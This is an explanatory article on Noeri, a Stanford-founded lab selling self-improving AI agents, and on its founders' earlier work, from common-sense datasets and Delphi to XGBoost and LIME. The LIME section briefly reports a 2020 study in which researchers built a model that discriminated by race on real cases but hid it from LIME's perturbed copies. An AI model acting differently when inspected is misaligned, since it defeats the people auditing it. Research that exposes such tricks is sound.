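# Noeri, the Stanford-founded lab building self-improving AI for companies to own

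## What is Noeri, and what did it announce in November 2026?

Noeri is an artificial intelligence lab with offices in Palo Alto, California, and Zurich. Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, both computer science professors at Stanford University, founded it in May 2026, according to Kim (2026) in *Noeri AI*, and they run it as co-chief executives. The lab builds what it calls self-improving AI: systems that do a company's work, track the results, and change themselves to do it better next time. Each customer is supposed to end up owning specialised AI, instead of renting a general-purpose model from one of the large labs as many companies now do.

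Noeri announced itself publicly on Monday 16 November 2026 with a press release, *Noeri, Founded by Leading Stanford AI Professors, Launches with $110 Million* (2026). Dina (2026) reported that day, in *Stanford professors’ AI lab Noeri launches with $110m, backed by Nvidia*, that Menlo Ventures led the funding round. The other venture capital firms in the round were NEA, Wing Venture Capital, Kindred Ventures and Madrona Venture Group. Nvidia (which sells AI chips), Snowflake (data storage) and the investment arm of Cisco (networking equipment) joined as strategic investors, meaning companies whose own business could gain from the startup's success. In Kim's paraphrase, Menlo partner Venky Ganesan said the firm led the round because academic research of this standard very rarely goes straight into corporate use.

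Noeri did not disclose its valuation, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the company the $110 million bought. The launch announcement also did not give the funding a label such as "seed" or "Series A", which usually indicates how far along a startup is. Noeri's home page, *The plural of intelligence*, shows its investors' logos but no customers or prices. Potential customers fill in a form to say which agent they want to improve or build, and Noeri promises to work "alongside your teams". That looks more like a service sold through individual contracts than a product with set prices, although Noeri has not described its terms. The company is about six months old, so the investors were probably paying mostly for its people.

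### The parts of an AI agent

A system that helps an insurer with car claims illustrates what Noeri works on. The system is built around a model, a program that takes in text or images and produces text. Its output depends on its parameters, usually billions of numbers that its maker set by training it on a very large body of data. Given a photograph of a dented door and a garage's estimate, the model might reply that the estimate looks high for that kind of damage.

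The insurer can use either a closed model or an open-weight one. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, is available only through a service that its maker controls. The insurer sends each claim over the internet, gets an answer back, and pays according to how much text is sent and received. With an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the insurer can download the parameters, also called weights. Within the licence's limits, it can then alter the model and run it on machines that it chooses and pays for.

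A model by itself only answers what someone asks it. Handling an insurance claim also requires finding the policy, checking that the cover had started, comparing the estimate with the current price of parts and writing to the customer. An agent is an AI system that works through steps like these on its own, using tools such as a search function or the insurer's policy database. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent, including the written instructions, the tools, any memory of earlier claims and the order of the steps. Two insurers could use the same model and get quite different results because one had built a better harness.

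Suppose the agent keeps approving claims for hail damage that the policy excludes. The insurer's engineers could rewrite the instructions or add a tool that fetches the exclusions before the model looks at any photographs. Both fixes change the harness but not the model. The engineers could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data, such as several thousand old claims and the decisions experienced staff made on them. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. If the model is open-weight, the insurer holds the altered copy and can use it indefinitely. If the model is closed, its maker may not offer fine-tuning, and a maker that does normally keeps the altered parameters.

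### What Noeri sells

Engineers at many companies already do this sort of repair by hand. Noeri's product automates much of it. According to Dina, the system studies a company's data and workflows, then changes the instructions, the tools, and the choice of which model handles each step. It also changes the models themselves where the gain would justify the cost. Noeri says this happens in a continuous loop while the agent is in everyday use. The system learns from the outcomes of the agent's work, upgrades tools and models, and looks for further gains. For the insurer, the system would use every claim on which a human handler overruled the agent to make the next revision. Noeri says the system needs little labelled data, so the insurer would not have to pay people to mark thousands of examples as right or wrong before starting.

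The company measures quality and cost on the customer's own work, using the customer's own criteria, rather than on a public benchmark (a standard test anyone can use to compare models). This makes sense for the insurer, which cares about results on its own claims. It also means that outsiders will not be able to see most of the evidence about how well the product works, because it will stay inside customers' businesses.

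In the launch version of Noeri's self-improving AI, each change comes with an explanation and goes to a person for approval, much as programmers review a colleague's code before it goes live. Wheatley (2026) also reported this in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*. How much protection the review gives will depend on what has changed. A claims manager can check a new instruction about hail damage by reading it. That isn't possible with the few billion parameters that may change in a fine-tuned model, so the reviewer has to rely on the explanation and on whatever tests the new version has passed.

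Noeri's system works with both closed and open-weight models, and customers own their data and the workflows and models they build. Ownership is worth less when the underlying model is closed. An insurer using one would own the harness but still rent the model that processes its claims. Noeri's immediate sales pitch is about money, but Choi and Guestrin also make a broader argument for ownership, comparing a single centralised AI to a consultant who also advises every competitor.

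Guestrin told the press that every company Noeri talks to is "riding the same curve", because it can either pay more for the best model or accept worse results from a cheaper one. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), posted on 23 November, includes an example of this tradeoff. It gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench, a test of workflow automation from the software company Zapier, at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. At the low setting, the model fully completed 40.2% of tasks at about 18 cents a task. At the highest setting in the comparison, it completed 56.0% at about 35 cents a task. A business with a million such tasks a year would pay roughly $170,000 more for the higher setting, and 44% of the tasks would still not be fully completed.

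The same post contains Noeri's first public test results. Its agents scored highest on five of eight benchmarks and roughly matched the better of two closed models on the other three. The improvement loop in those tests started from an open-weight model. According to the launch description, the system works with both open-weight and closed models, but Noeri has so far published results only for the open-weight version.

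Noeri's other market is scientific research, where it wants its AI to form hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results, on problems that range from new molecules and proteins to complex technical systems, Dina reports. The company's reasoning is again partly about price. A search for a useful molecule may take a great many attempts, most of which fail, and a small specialised model makes each attempt cheaper. An insurer's system can learn from years of settled claims, but a system looking for a new protein has to learn from experiments because no one has found the answer yet.

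### The people and the name

Choi earned a degree from Seoul National University and a doctorate from Cornell, then taught at the University of Washington and was a senior research director at Nvidia before joining Stanford in 2025, according to Kim. Choi also led research at the non-profit institute Ai2 and holds a MacArthur fellowship, often called the "genius grant". Guestrin directs the Stanford AI Lab and co-created XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning tool. Noeri is Guestrin's seventh startup. Apple bought an earlier one, Turi, in 2016, and Guestrin went on to lead machine learning and AI at Apple.

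Noeri names seventeen more people as its founding team: Andreas Krause, Avery Frankenberg, Charlie Maalouf, Danqi Chen, Jaehun Jung, Jenn Lu Bronzo, Jiacheng Liu, Jonas Hübotter, Jonathan Thomm, Josh Ford, Karla Vega, Pan Lu, Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, Thomas Kleine Buening, Vivek Raghuram, Ximing Lu and Yuda Song. Ammanabrolu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, has worked for more than a decade on language agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well.

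The research programme on Noeri's site is broad for a group of its size. It covers systems that generate their own training data and build their own tools, methods for mastering a subject with little data and computing power, models that keep learning after deployment without forgetting what they knew, and teams of models that propose and test new ideas. Noeri has not said how much of this is already in the product.

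The name, pronounced "noh-EH-ree", is the plural of the Latin *noerus*, "intelligent, gifted with understanding". The company chose the plural because Choi and Guestrin want many different AIs, each built and owned by the people who know a particular problem best, rather than a single superintelligence owned by a few. Choi told Kim that only a very small number of experts can now develop AI.

### The microbiology project

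Choi told Bloomberg at the launch that the idea for the company came partly from work at Stanford. A microbiology and immunology team there wanted a cheaper way to use OpenAI's models. In Wheatley's retelling, Choi and Guestrin developed a small model that learned to use OpenAI's older models on the team's behalf. To their surprise, it outperformed GPT-5, a more advanced model than the older ones, on that team's projects.

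No paper on the project appears to be public, and the press accounts leave out most of what a reader would need to judge it, including the tasks, the older models, the size of the small model, the margin of the win and the money saved. The small model was trained on the team's kind of problem, but it is unclear whether GPT-5 got any comparable help, such as careful instructions or worked examples. If GPT-5 had no such help, the result shows that preparation can make up for a weaker model, which is interesting but less surprising than it first sounds. GPT-5 was also more than a year old when Choi told the story, as OpenAI had released it in August 2025.

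For now this is a founder's anecdote, but it is quite plausible because other researchers have published a similar arrangement in detail. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), a team with no connection to Noeri trained small open-weight models, including one with about seven billion parameters, to advise closed models. The advisor reads a task and writes advice. The closed model reads both and produces an answer, which is scored. Reinforcement learning uses the score to adjust the advisor's parameters, so over many rounds it learns to write more helpful advice. The closed model never changes, and the researchers don't need access to its internals.

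They chose tasks that a closed model has the general ability to do but for which it lacks some particular knowledge, such as an individual user's preferences. The trained advisors improved the work of leading closed models on these tasks, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A closed model might well also lack knowledge of a research group's own methods and unpublished data, but we can only guess whether this was true for the Stanford team.

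Training an advisor on 200 examples, with 20 passes through them and eight attempts at each, takes 32,000 calls to the closed model (200 × 20 × 8). The researchers estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a model such as GPT-5. They therefore trained the advisor with a cheap closed model, GPT-4o mini, and then used it with the expensive ones, which cut the training cost by orders of magnitude. The Stanford project, as Choi describes it, kept the older models for the work itself, so any saving would have recurred each time the team used the system.

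Under an arrangement like that, the laboratory owns a small model but still depends on OpenAI, which can raise the price of its older models or retire them. If OpenAI retires a model, an advisor trained to work with it may need retraining to work well with the replacement. The loop that Noeri tested in November avoids the problem by starting from an open-weight model, which its user can keep.

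## What did Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin work on before Noeri?

The microbiology project used a small model to direct larger ones. Choi had published a different way of combining small and large models in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. That work grew out of her long effort to give computers common sense. Guestrin's background is in efficient algorithms, several of which became widely used software in the field.

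### Choi and common sense

After university in Seoul, Choi worked as a software developer at Microsoft in Seattle around 2000. She then did a doctorate at Cornell under Claire Cardie in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In *Yejin Choi* (2025), an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, she recalls that many people advised her against it because AI was not yet popular.

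After Cornell, Choi became an assistant professor at Stony Brook University in New York. There she worked with Jeff Hancock, who studies social media, on a model that detected fake product reviews from their wording. A reviewer's use of pronouns, or a preference for nouns over adverbs, was a good clue. The University of Washington hired her in 2014, and she later held a joint appointment at Ai2, also in Seattle.

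In Seattle, Choi took up common sense, a problem most AI researchers had abandoned. It was a central goal of AI in the 1970s and 1980s, but attempts to write it into programs went so badly that the subject became taboo, she said in Gizmodo's *Interview With a Genius* (2022). To show why it mattered, she cited Amazon's Alexa, which once suggested that a child touch an electrical socket with a penny. The idea came from an internet meme, and Alexa lacked the knowledge that it was dangerous. Choi thought the problem deserved another attempt because researchers now had neural networks and far more data and computing power, and could pay many people online to do small tasks.

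Choi was part of the team that built *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018), a collection of everyday if-then knowledge written by paid online workers. The team started with about 24,000 short events, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", taken from stories, books and lists of idioms. Workers then answered questions about what probably came before each event, what would come after it, and how the people involved would feel. The answers fell into nine types. For the compliment, these include what X intended (to be nice), how Y feels (flattered), what Y does as a result (smiles) and how people would describe X (caring).

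Up to three workers answered each question, and each could give up to four answers, since most events have several likely causes and effects. This produced 877,000 entries. Other workers checked a sample and judged 86.2% of it valid. The team relied on workers, even though extracting the knowledge from existing text would have been much cheaper, because people seldom write down what everybody knows. A reporter may write that a man called the police but leave out that he first had to dial a number.

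ATOMIC's 877,000 entries cover only the events on its list, so in *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) trained a model to produce entries for new events. They started with GPT, an early OpenAI model trained on thousands of books, and fine-tuned it on about 710,000 of the ATOMIC entries. Each training example gave the model an event and a relation, such as "PersonX goes to the mall" and "intention". Training adjusted the model's parameters to make the recorded answer, "to buy clothes", more probable. The model could then generate a likely cause or effect for an event that was not in its training data.

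Human judges accepted 77.5% of COMET's answers when it gave one per question, compared with 86.2% of the entries people had written. When each model gave ten answers per question, judges accepted 56.5% of COMET's and 47.9% of those from the best model in the original ATOMIC paper. Bosselut and colleagues also trained a version of COMET without GPT's earlier training, and judges accepted only 49.5% of its answers. So most of the improvement over the older model came from what GPT had already learned from ordinary text. ATOMIC probably helped mainly by drawing out that knowledge in a usable form.

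### A student that beat its teacher

*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) tested whether language models had absorbed enough common sense to write training examples in place of people. It used GPT-3, the leading language model of the time. Choi was the senior author, and Ximing Lu, now on Noeri's founding team, was a co-author.

Distillation means training a student model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. In the classic version, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. That works when there are a few dozen possible answers, but there are far too many possible sentences, and OpenAI did not make GPT-3's full probabilities available. West and colleagues instead had GPT-3 generate text and trained the student on it. They called the method "symbolic" because the knowledge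 passes from teacher to student in words that people can read and check.

The researchers began with the events, giving GPT-3 ten examples picked at random from a set of 100 good ones and having it continue the list. Repeating this many times produced 165,000 different events. The human-written collection they used for comparison, a later edition of ATOMIC, had 6,200.

To get causes and effects, they then gave GPT-3 ten worked examples for each event and each of seven relation types, and had it generate ten inferences. This comes to about 11.6 million inferences (165,000 events × 7 × 10), of which 6.5 million remained after the team removed duplicates and fragments. The team put the cost at about $6,000, or about a tenth of a cent per remaining entry. The comparable part of the human-written collection had about 600,000 entries and cost roughly $40,000, or between six and seven cents per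 entry.

Many of the machine-written entries were wrong. In one, X cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. Human raters accepted 78.5% of the entries, against 86.8% of the human-written ones. To filter out the bad ones, the team paid people to mark 10,000 entries as acceptable or not, then trained a small model, the critic, to predict these judgments. The critic scored all 6.5 million entries. When the team removed the lowest-scoring fifth, the acceptance rate rose to 88.4%. A much stricter cutoff left 2.5 million entries, still four times as many as people had written. Raters accepted 96.4% of these, a higher rate than for the human-written entries.

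Let P(x) be the probability that GPT-3 generates the entry x, and let A(x) be 1 if the critic accepts x and 0 if it doesn't. The student learns from an improved teacher whose probabilities are proportional to P(x) × A(x). Rejected entries have zero probability, and the others keep their relative frequencies. If S(x) is the student's probability for x, training minimises the average of −log S(x) over the improved teacher's entries. That average is low when the student assigns high probabilities to entries that the improved teacher often produces.

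Finally, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the remaining entries. Human raters judged its answers and those of several other models on 1,000 new questions.

| Model | What it learned the task from | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Nothing | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 (the teacher) | Ten examples in each prompt | 73.3% |
| Student, no critic | 6.5 million machine-written entries | 78.4% |
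| GPT-2 XL, human data | The human-written collection | 81.5% |
| Student, moderate filter | 4.4 million machine-written entries | 82.9% |
| Student, strict filter | 2.5 million machine-written entries | 87.5% |

The best student model beat its teacher, GPT-3, by 14 points. Five of those points came from training on GPT-3's unfiltered output, which is surprising because the student could have copied the mistakes in it. West and colleagues suggest that the student doesn't learn some of those mistakes, and that training on a single subject helps. The other nine points came from filtering the output with a critic trained on 10,000 human judgements. GPT-3 had no such help in the comparison.

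The paper describes the student as 100 times smaller than its teacher, which is true of the largest version of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that generated the events. But the researchers used a smaller version, Curie, for the inferences to save money. They say they used the same method in the comparison, so the student probably beat Curie and not the larger model. The student could make only seven kinds of inference about everyday events, while GPT-3 could also translate a letter or summarise a report.

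These models are now far out of date, but the method of generating data, filtering it and training on it has become common. A company that uses it may own its student model outright but still have had to follow the terms of the teacher model's owner. West and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had OpenAI's permission to release the text that GPT-3 generated.

### Delphi

Also in October 2021, Choi's group put a more controversial model online. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, had trained the model, Delphi, to give moral judgements on everyday situations. They started from a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model that had already learned to answer common-sense questions, and fine-tuned it on 1.7 million judgements from online workers. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear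 to please a child as wrong.

Delphi agreed with the workers on 92.8% of the situations held back from training. GPT-3 agreed on 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with thirty examples in its prompt. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reported 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. The comparison favours Delphi because the test judgements came from the same collection as its training data. A model that had never seen the collection could give a sensible answer that these workers did not share.

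The public demo received more than four million queries. Visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and even pro-genocide answers, according to the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, but $15 billion as "wasteful". Within days the team added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required visitors to tick three boxes before asking anything.

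In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) raised more fundamental objections to Delphi than its embarrassing answers. Jiang and colleagues had called Delphi descriptive, meaning that it reports what people think rather than what is right. Talat and colleagues replied that a machine that answers "it's wrong" about a new situation is telling the user what ought to happen, whatever its makers intended. A survey can be more accurate for reporting that people are split over a question, but Delphi had to give a single verdict. Talat and colleagues also argued that the average opinion of the moment is a poor guide to ethics, because moral norms change through debate, often when people dissent from the majority.

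They also criticised the data. Much of it began on Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the workers whose backgrounds were known were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States. Some of the judgements weren't about morality. For example, Delphi said it was "bad" to drink soy milk if you have a soy allergy, which is medical advice. Finally, nobody can hold a model responsible for a bad moral decision, and it was unclear who would be responsible instead.

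Choi told Gizmodo that she would have handled the online demo a little differently if she had known how much attention it would get, because people shared screenshots without the disclaimer. She defended the research itself, saying that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, so ignoring the subject solves nothing. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues argue that general rules often conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and that examples can capture how people settle such cases. They add that collecting judgements from many people leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find moral principles by studying many people's judgements. Rawls later added that principles of justice must sometimes overrule popular opinion. The researchers accept that Delphi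 draws on people's judgements but does not apply principles that could overrule them.

The 2025 paper also describes Delphi more modestly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants. That addresses part of the criticism, but someone who types in a question and reads "it's wrong" still can't tell whose opinion it is or how many of the workers disagreed. The researchers also used Delphi to steer other systems, for example to pick the most moral sentences for a story generator. This made its output a standard for another system to meet, which Talat and colleagues had objected to. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, another member of Noeri's founding team, led a 2022 project that used Delphi to keep agents in text-based games within social norms.

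One part of the project resembles what Noeri now offers. Jiang and colleagues collected questions that Delphi had got wrong in its public demo, paid people to supply better judgements, and trained an improved version on them. To measure bias, they tested both models on statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". The original model failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases and the improved one in 0.7%. Noeri wants to run a similar cycle of use, correction and retraining continuously inside a company.

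Choi received a MacArthur fellowship in 2022, with an $800,000 grant. When she moved from Nvidia to Stanford in January 2025, Stanford HAI (2025) announced that she would work on the shift from large language models to small ones. In an interview published the same day, Choi said current large models were too big and expensive, and only a few technology companies could build them. She also planned to work on pluralistic alignment, the idea that AI should allow for questions with more than one good answer.

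### Guestrin and the placement of sensors

Guestrin has an engineering degree from the University of São Paulo and a doctorate from Stanford, according to MLconf, a machine-learning conference where he spoke. He worked at Intel's research lab in Berkeley and joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in 2004. One of his doctoral students there was Andreas Krause, who is now a professor at ETH Zurich and a member of Noeri's founding team.

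Krause and Guestrin worked on where to put sensors. Suppose a city wants to detect contamination in its water supply and can afford five sensors for a network with 10,000 junctions. There are about 800 million billion ways to choose five junctions, too many to compare one by one. A greedy algorithm instead picks the best single location, then the location that adds most to the first, and so on until the sensors run out.

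Greedy selection can miss the best answer. Suppose there are ten possible contamination events and two sensors to place. A sensor at junction A would detect events 3 to 8, one at B events 1 to 5, and one at C events 6 to 10. The greedy algorithm picks A first because it detects the most events, six. Adding either B or C then detects only two more, for a total of eight, while B and C together would have detected all ten.

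The algorithm did reasonably well here, and mathematicians had known since 1978 that it can never do very badly when a problem has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. In this case, a new sensor adds less, or at least no more, when more sensors are already in place. If that holds and an extra sensor never does harm, greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result.

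To prove this, suppose the city has k sensors to place. At any stage, adding all k sensors from the best set would close the whole gap between the current result and the best one. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those sensors must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy algorithm picks the most useful sensor, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

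Krause, Guestrin and their co-authors showed that several practical measures of a good sensor layout have diminishing returns, at least approximately, so a version of the guarantee applies. They also made the search faster. Adding other sensors can only shrink a location's benefit, so a benefit calculated earlier is an upper limit on the current one. If the top candidate's updated benefit is still higher than every other location's old figure, the algorithm can choose it without recalculating the rest. In their 2007 paper *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks*, written with Jure Leskovec and others, this method ran up to 700 times faster than plain greedy selection. It could also choose which blogs to read to catch most big stories early.

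The guarantee fails when things are useful only in combination. If two sensors can locate a leak together but not separately, a greedy algorithm would assign no value to either one alone.

### GraphLab

Around 2010, many datasets were too big for one computer. The standard way to process them was MapReduce, a system from Google that cuts data into pieces and processes them separately on different machines. This works well for a job like counting words but is awkward for ranking web pages, because a page's score depends on the scores of the pages that link to it, which may be on other machines.

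Guestrin's group at Carnegie Mellon built GraphLab for problems of this kind. The programmer describes the data as a graph, a set of points with links between them, and writes one short rule for updating a point from its neighbours. GraphLab applies the rule to many points at once and stops two machines from changing the same neighbourhood at the same time. It updates a point again only if a neighbour has changed enough to affect it. Most web pages' scores settle quickly, so the computers can work on the few that are still changing, whereas MapReduce would go through every page again in each round. PowerGraph, a 2012 successor, could also split the work for a single point with an enormous number of links, such as a celebrity's account on a social network, across several machines.

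Guestrin moved to the University of Washington in 2012 as the Amazon Professor of Machine Learning. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos had recruited him to the region, according to Siebel Scholars' *ML & AI* (2016), a newsletter from the scholarship programme that supported him at Stanford. In 2013 he turned GraphLab into a company. Its first investors included Madrona and NEA, which have also invested in Noeri.

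### XGBoost

XGBoost began as a project of Tianqi Chen, a doctoral student in Guestrin's group at Washington. It makes predictions from tables of data. An insurer could use it to estimate a car's repair cost from its age, model and type of damage.

XGBoost builds many small decision trees. Each tree sorts claims with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car is more than five years old, until each claim ends up in a group called a leaf, which has a number. XGBoost adds the numbers from all the trees, and each new tree corrects the errors that the earlier ones left. Without some restraint, the later trees would start to fit chance details in the data, such as one unusually expensive bumper.

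Chen and Guestrin's 2016 paper on XGBoost builds the restraint into the quantity that the program minimises, its objective:

total prediction error + (γT + ½λ × the sum of w²) for each tree

Here T is the number of leaves in a tree and w is the value of a leaf. The setting γ controls the penalty for each extra leaf, and λ controls the penalty for large leaf values. Adding such penalties is called regularisation.

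To find the best value for a leaf, XGBoost approximates the error with a curve that is easy to minimise. It needs two numbers for each claim: the slope of the error at the current prediction and the curvature. Call the sum of the slopes in a leaf G and the sum of the curvatures H. Adding w to every prediction in the leaf changes the objective by about Gw + ½(H + λ)w². This is lowest where its derivative, G + (H + λ)w, equals zero, which gives

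w = −G / (H + λ)

Suppose the current estimate for every claim is $1,000, and three claims in a leaf actually cost $1,200, $1,300 and $1,300. If the error measure is half the squared difference, each claim's slope is the estimate minus the actual cost, and its curvature is 1. In units of $100, the slopes are −2, −3 and −3, so G = −8 and H = 3. With λ = 1, the leaf's value is 8/4 = 2, which means the new tree raises these estimates by $200. The estimates were too low by $267 on average, so λ has reduced the correction by a quarter.

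If a leaf holds just one claim, which cost $1,800, G is again −8 but H is only 1, so the value is 8/2 = 4. The tree corrects $400 of an $800 error. In a leaf with a hundred claims, it would correct about 99% of the average error. The penalty therefore matters most in leaves with very few examples.

The same sums tell XGBoost whether to split a group of claims in two. Each leaf contributes G²/(H + λ), and a split has to raise the total by enough to pay for the extra leaf. Say the original three claims share a leaf with three others whose estimates were too high by $200, $100 and $100. For those three, G = 4 and H = 3. For all six together, G = −4 and H = 6. The gain from separating them is

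½ × (64/4 + 16/4 − 16/7) − γ, or about 8.9 − γ

XGBoost makes the split if the result is above zero. It also scales down each tree's corrections so no single tree has too much influence.

Chen and Guestrin also engineered XGBoost to handle missing values, run on many processors at once and process tables too large for a computer's memory. In 2015, Kaggle, a website that runs data-prediction contests, published 29 winning solutions on its blog, and 17 of them used XGBoost. It is still a common first choice for data in tables.

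### LIME

People may be unable to tell why a model with hundreds of trees or billions of parameters makes its predictions, even when it predicts well. In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which explains a model's predictions one at a time. It works on any model because it needs only the inputs and outputs.

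Suppose a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being fraudulent. LIME makes many copies of the claim with different words missing and runs them all through the model. It then fits a simple formula that adds up a weight for each word, matching the model most closely on the copies most like the original. If the model's estimate falls by about 30 points whenever the phrase "no witnesses" is missing, that phrase gets a large weight. The formula is limited to a few words so that a person can read it. For photographs, LIME blanks out patches of the image instead of removing words.

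To test whether such explanations help, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training pictures had snow behind them and the huskies didn't, so the model learned to detect snow. The researchers showed its predictions to 27 students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten trusted the model at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

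A LIME explanation holds only near the case it explains, and because the altered copies are random, two runs can give different explanations. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues, including Singh, built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but not on LIME's artificial copies, so the explanations looked harmless. This requires deliberate deception, but a plausible explanation is still weaker evidence about a model than a test of how it behaves on real cases.

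### From Turi to Noeri

The GraphLab company changed its name to Dato in 2015 and then to Turi in 2016, after a trademark dispute with a company called Datto. It sold tools that helped software developers build machine learning into their products. Apple bought it for about $200 million in August 2016, according to the news site GeekWire. Guestrin then became a senior director at Apple, according to Stanford University's profile *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin*. In 2017 Apple released a free version of Turi's software, called Turi Create. Guestrin joined Stanford in 2021. Since then he has co-written papers on TextGrad, which improves AI systems through written feedback, and on test-time training, in which a model updates its parameters while it works on a problem.

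Noeri lists distillation among its research topics, and Choi's 2021 recipe would transfer naturally to a business. An insurer could have an expensive general model draft decisions on 100,000 old claims and ask experienced staff to check a few thousand of them. It could then train a critic on the staff's verdicts and train a small model on the drafts the critic accepts. The insurer would own the small model and could run it cheaply. Noeri has not said whether its product does this.

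Checking would be the hard part. West and colleagues could pay raters 17 cents for a task that took about 30 seconds, because anyone can tell that a man who can't find his shirt isn't wearing it. An insurance decision needs an expert to judge it, and it may take months to learn whether it was right. Noeri says its system needs little labelled data, so it must either use far fewer judgements than the 10,000 in the 2021 study or collect them from work that staff already do.

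Guestrin's record is the better evidence that the founders can turn research into something people use. His teams also produced LIME, GraphLab and Apache TVM, which prepares models to run efficiently on different kinds of chip. But XGBoost spread because it was free and people could install it without help and get good results the same afternoon. Noeri works alongside each customer's staff, which is slower and harder to repeat for many customers. Turi, which sold its tools to businesses, is a closer precedent, but Apple bought it only three years after it first raised funding.

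## Why would a company own its AI instead of renting it?

When a software company changes owners or plans, its customers can lose a product they depend on. Choi and Guestrin think companies that rent their AI take a bigger risk of the same kind. They make their case in *The Plural of Intelligence*, an essay on Noeri's website, and have added to it in interviews and product descriptions. They make four claims: that a shared model is like a consultant who also works for your competitors, that nobody has to choose between expensive strong models and cheap weak ones, that what an AI learns from a company's work should stay with that company, and that a single superintelligence would spread its blind spots to everyone. Only the last claim concerns society at large, so a company could reject it and still have good reasons to buy.

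### The consultant who advises every competitor

The essay Wheatley quotes describes a consultant who advises all of a company's rivals, can change terms at will and can never come in-house. Choi and Guestrin say few companies would build their core operations around such a consultant.

Companies do hire such people, though, sometimes for that very reason. In *PTW/PI All-Stars Book Club*, Martin, a former strategy consultant, describes competing proposals from McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain that all promised to use what the firm had learned from the client's direct competitors. Martin finds this shameful but concedes that clients seem happy to pay for it. According to an article in UnHerd, consultancies avoid legal trouble by giving rival clients separate teams, although the firm still profits whichever client wins.

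A closed model's parameters don't change while it answers, so an insurer's data can't reach a rival through the model, as it could through a consultant, unless the model's maker later trains on that data. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't train on business customers' data by default. If they keep that promise, the main competitive problem is that every rival can buy the same model on the same day, so the model alone gives no company an advantage.

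The complaint about changing terms has better support. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of programming software, had to its Claude models, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. An insurer doesn't compete with Anthropic, so it is unlikely to be cut off like this, but like the Stanford microbiology team, it still risks price rises and retired models.

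Most large companies already protect themselves by using several suppliers. A chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) shows the share of enterprises running three or more families of models rising from 68% to 81%. Messer recommends owning the harness, which lets a company replace the model inside it, although instructions written for one model may need rewriting for the next. The company then gets much of the independence that Choi and Guestrin want, without training anything.

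### Strong and expensive, or cheap and weak

Noeri responds to the price problem in its November post: "You can now own an AI that beats the one you rent." It bases this claim on benchmark results in the same post.

The idea is plausible for work that is frequent, narrow and easy to check. Choi's 2021 student model beat its teacher at everyday inferences but could do nothing else. An insurer with a million similar claims a year can spread the cost of a specialised model over all of them. But the same insurer might ask only once how a new regulation affects an old contract. It has no examples of that question to train on, so it still has to choose between a good, expensive model and a worse, cheap one.

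For this reason, some people who favour ownership recommend combining it with renting. Neely (2026), in *Rent the frontier model, own the one trained on your work*, summarises the investor Matt Turck's argument that companies should rent frontier models, the most capable available, for general work and own smaller open-weight models trained on their particular jobs. Agents use far more text than chatbots, so companies' bills have grown as their agents succeeded. Meanwhile, open-weight models have become good enough to take over some of the work.

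### Who keeps what the agent learns

Each time an agent handles a claim, it can leave a record of what it tried, which tools it used and where it failed. Neely says companies throw away almost all of these records, even though they could turn them into practice tasks for a model of their own.

Jumper (2026), in *The Model Is Rented. The Memory Should Be Yours*, warns of what can happen when a supplier does the learning instead of the company. In 2000 Toys "R" Us agreed to a ten-year partnership in which it chose and bought the toys while Amazon ran the online shop, the deliveries and the customer service. Amazon saw every search and abandoned basket, so it had the better chance to learn how people shop online. The partnership ended in court over a different issue. Toys "R" Us said Amazon had broken a promise of exclusivity by letting other merchants sell toys on its site, so the case is also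 an argument for careful contracts.

A company can store the logs of a rented model, so it doesn't need to own one to keep its records. Owning an open-weight model lets it train on those logs as it likes, though OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. An insurer's private claims model probably doesn't compete with either company, but the insurer's lawyers would want to check.

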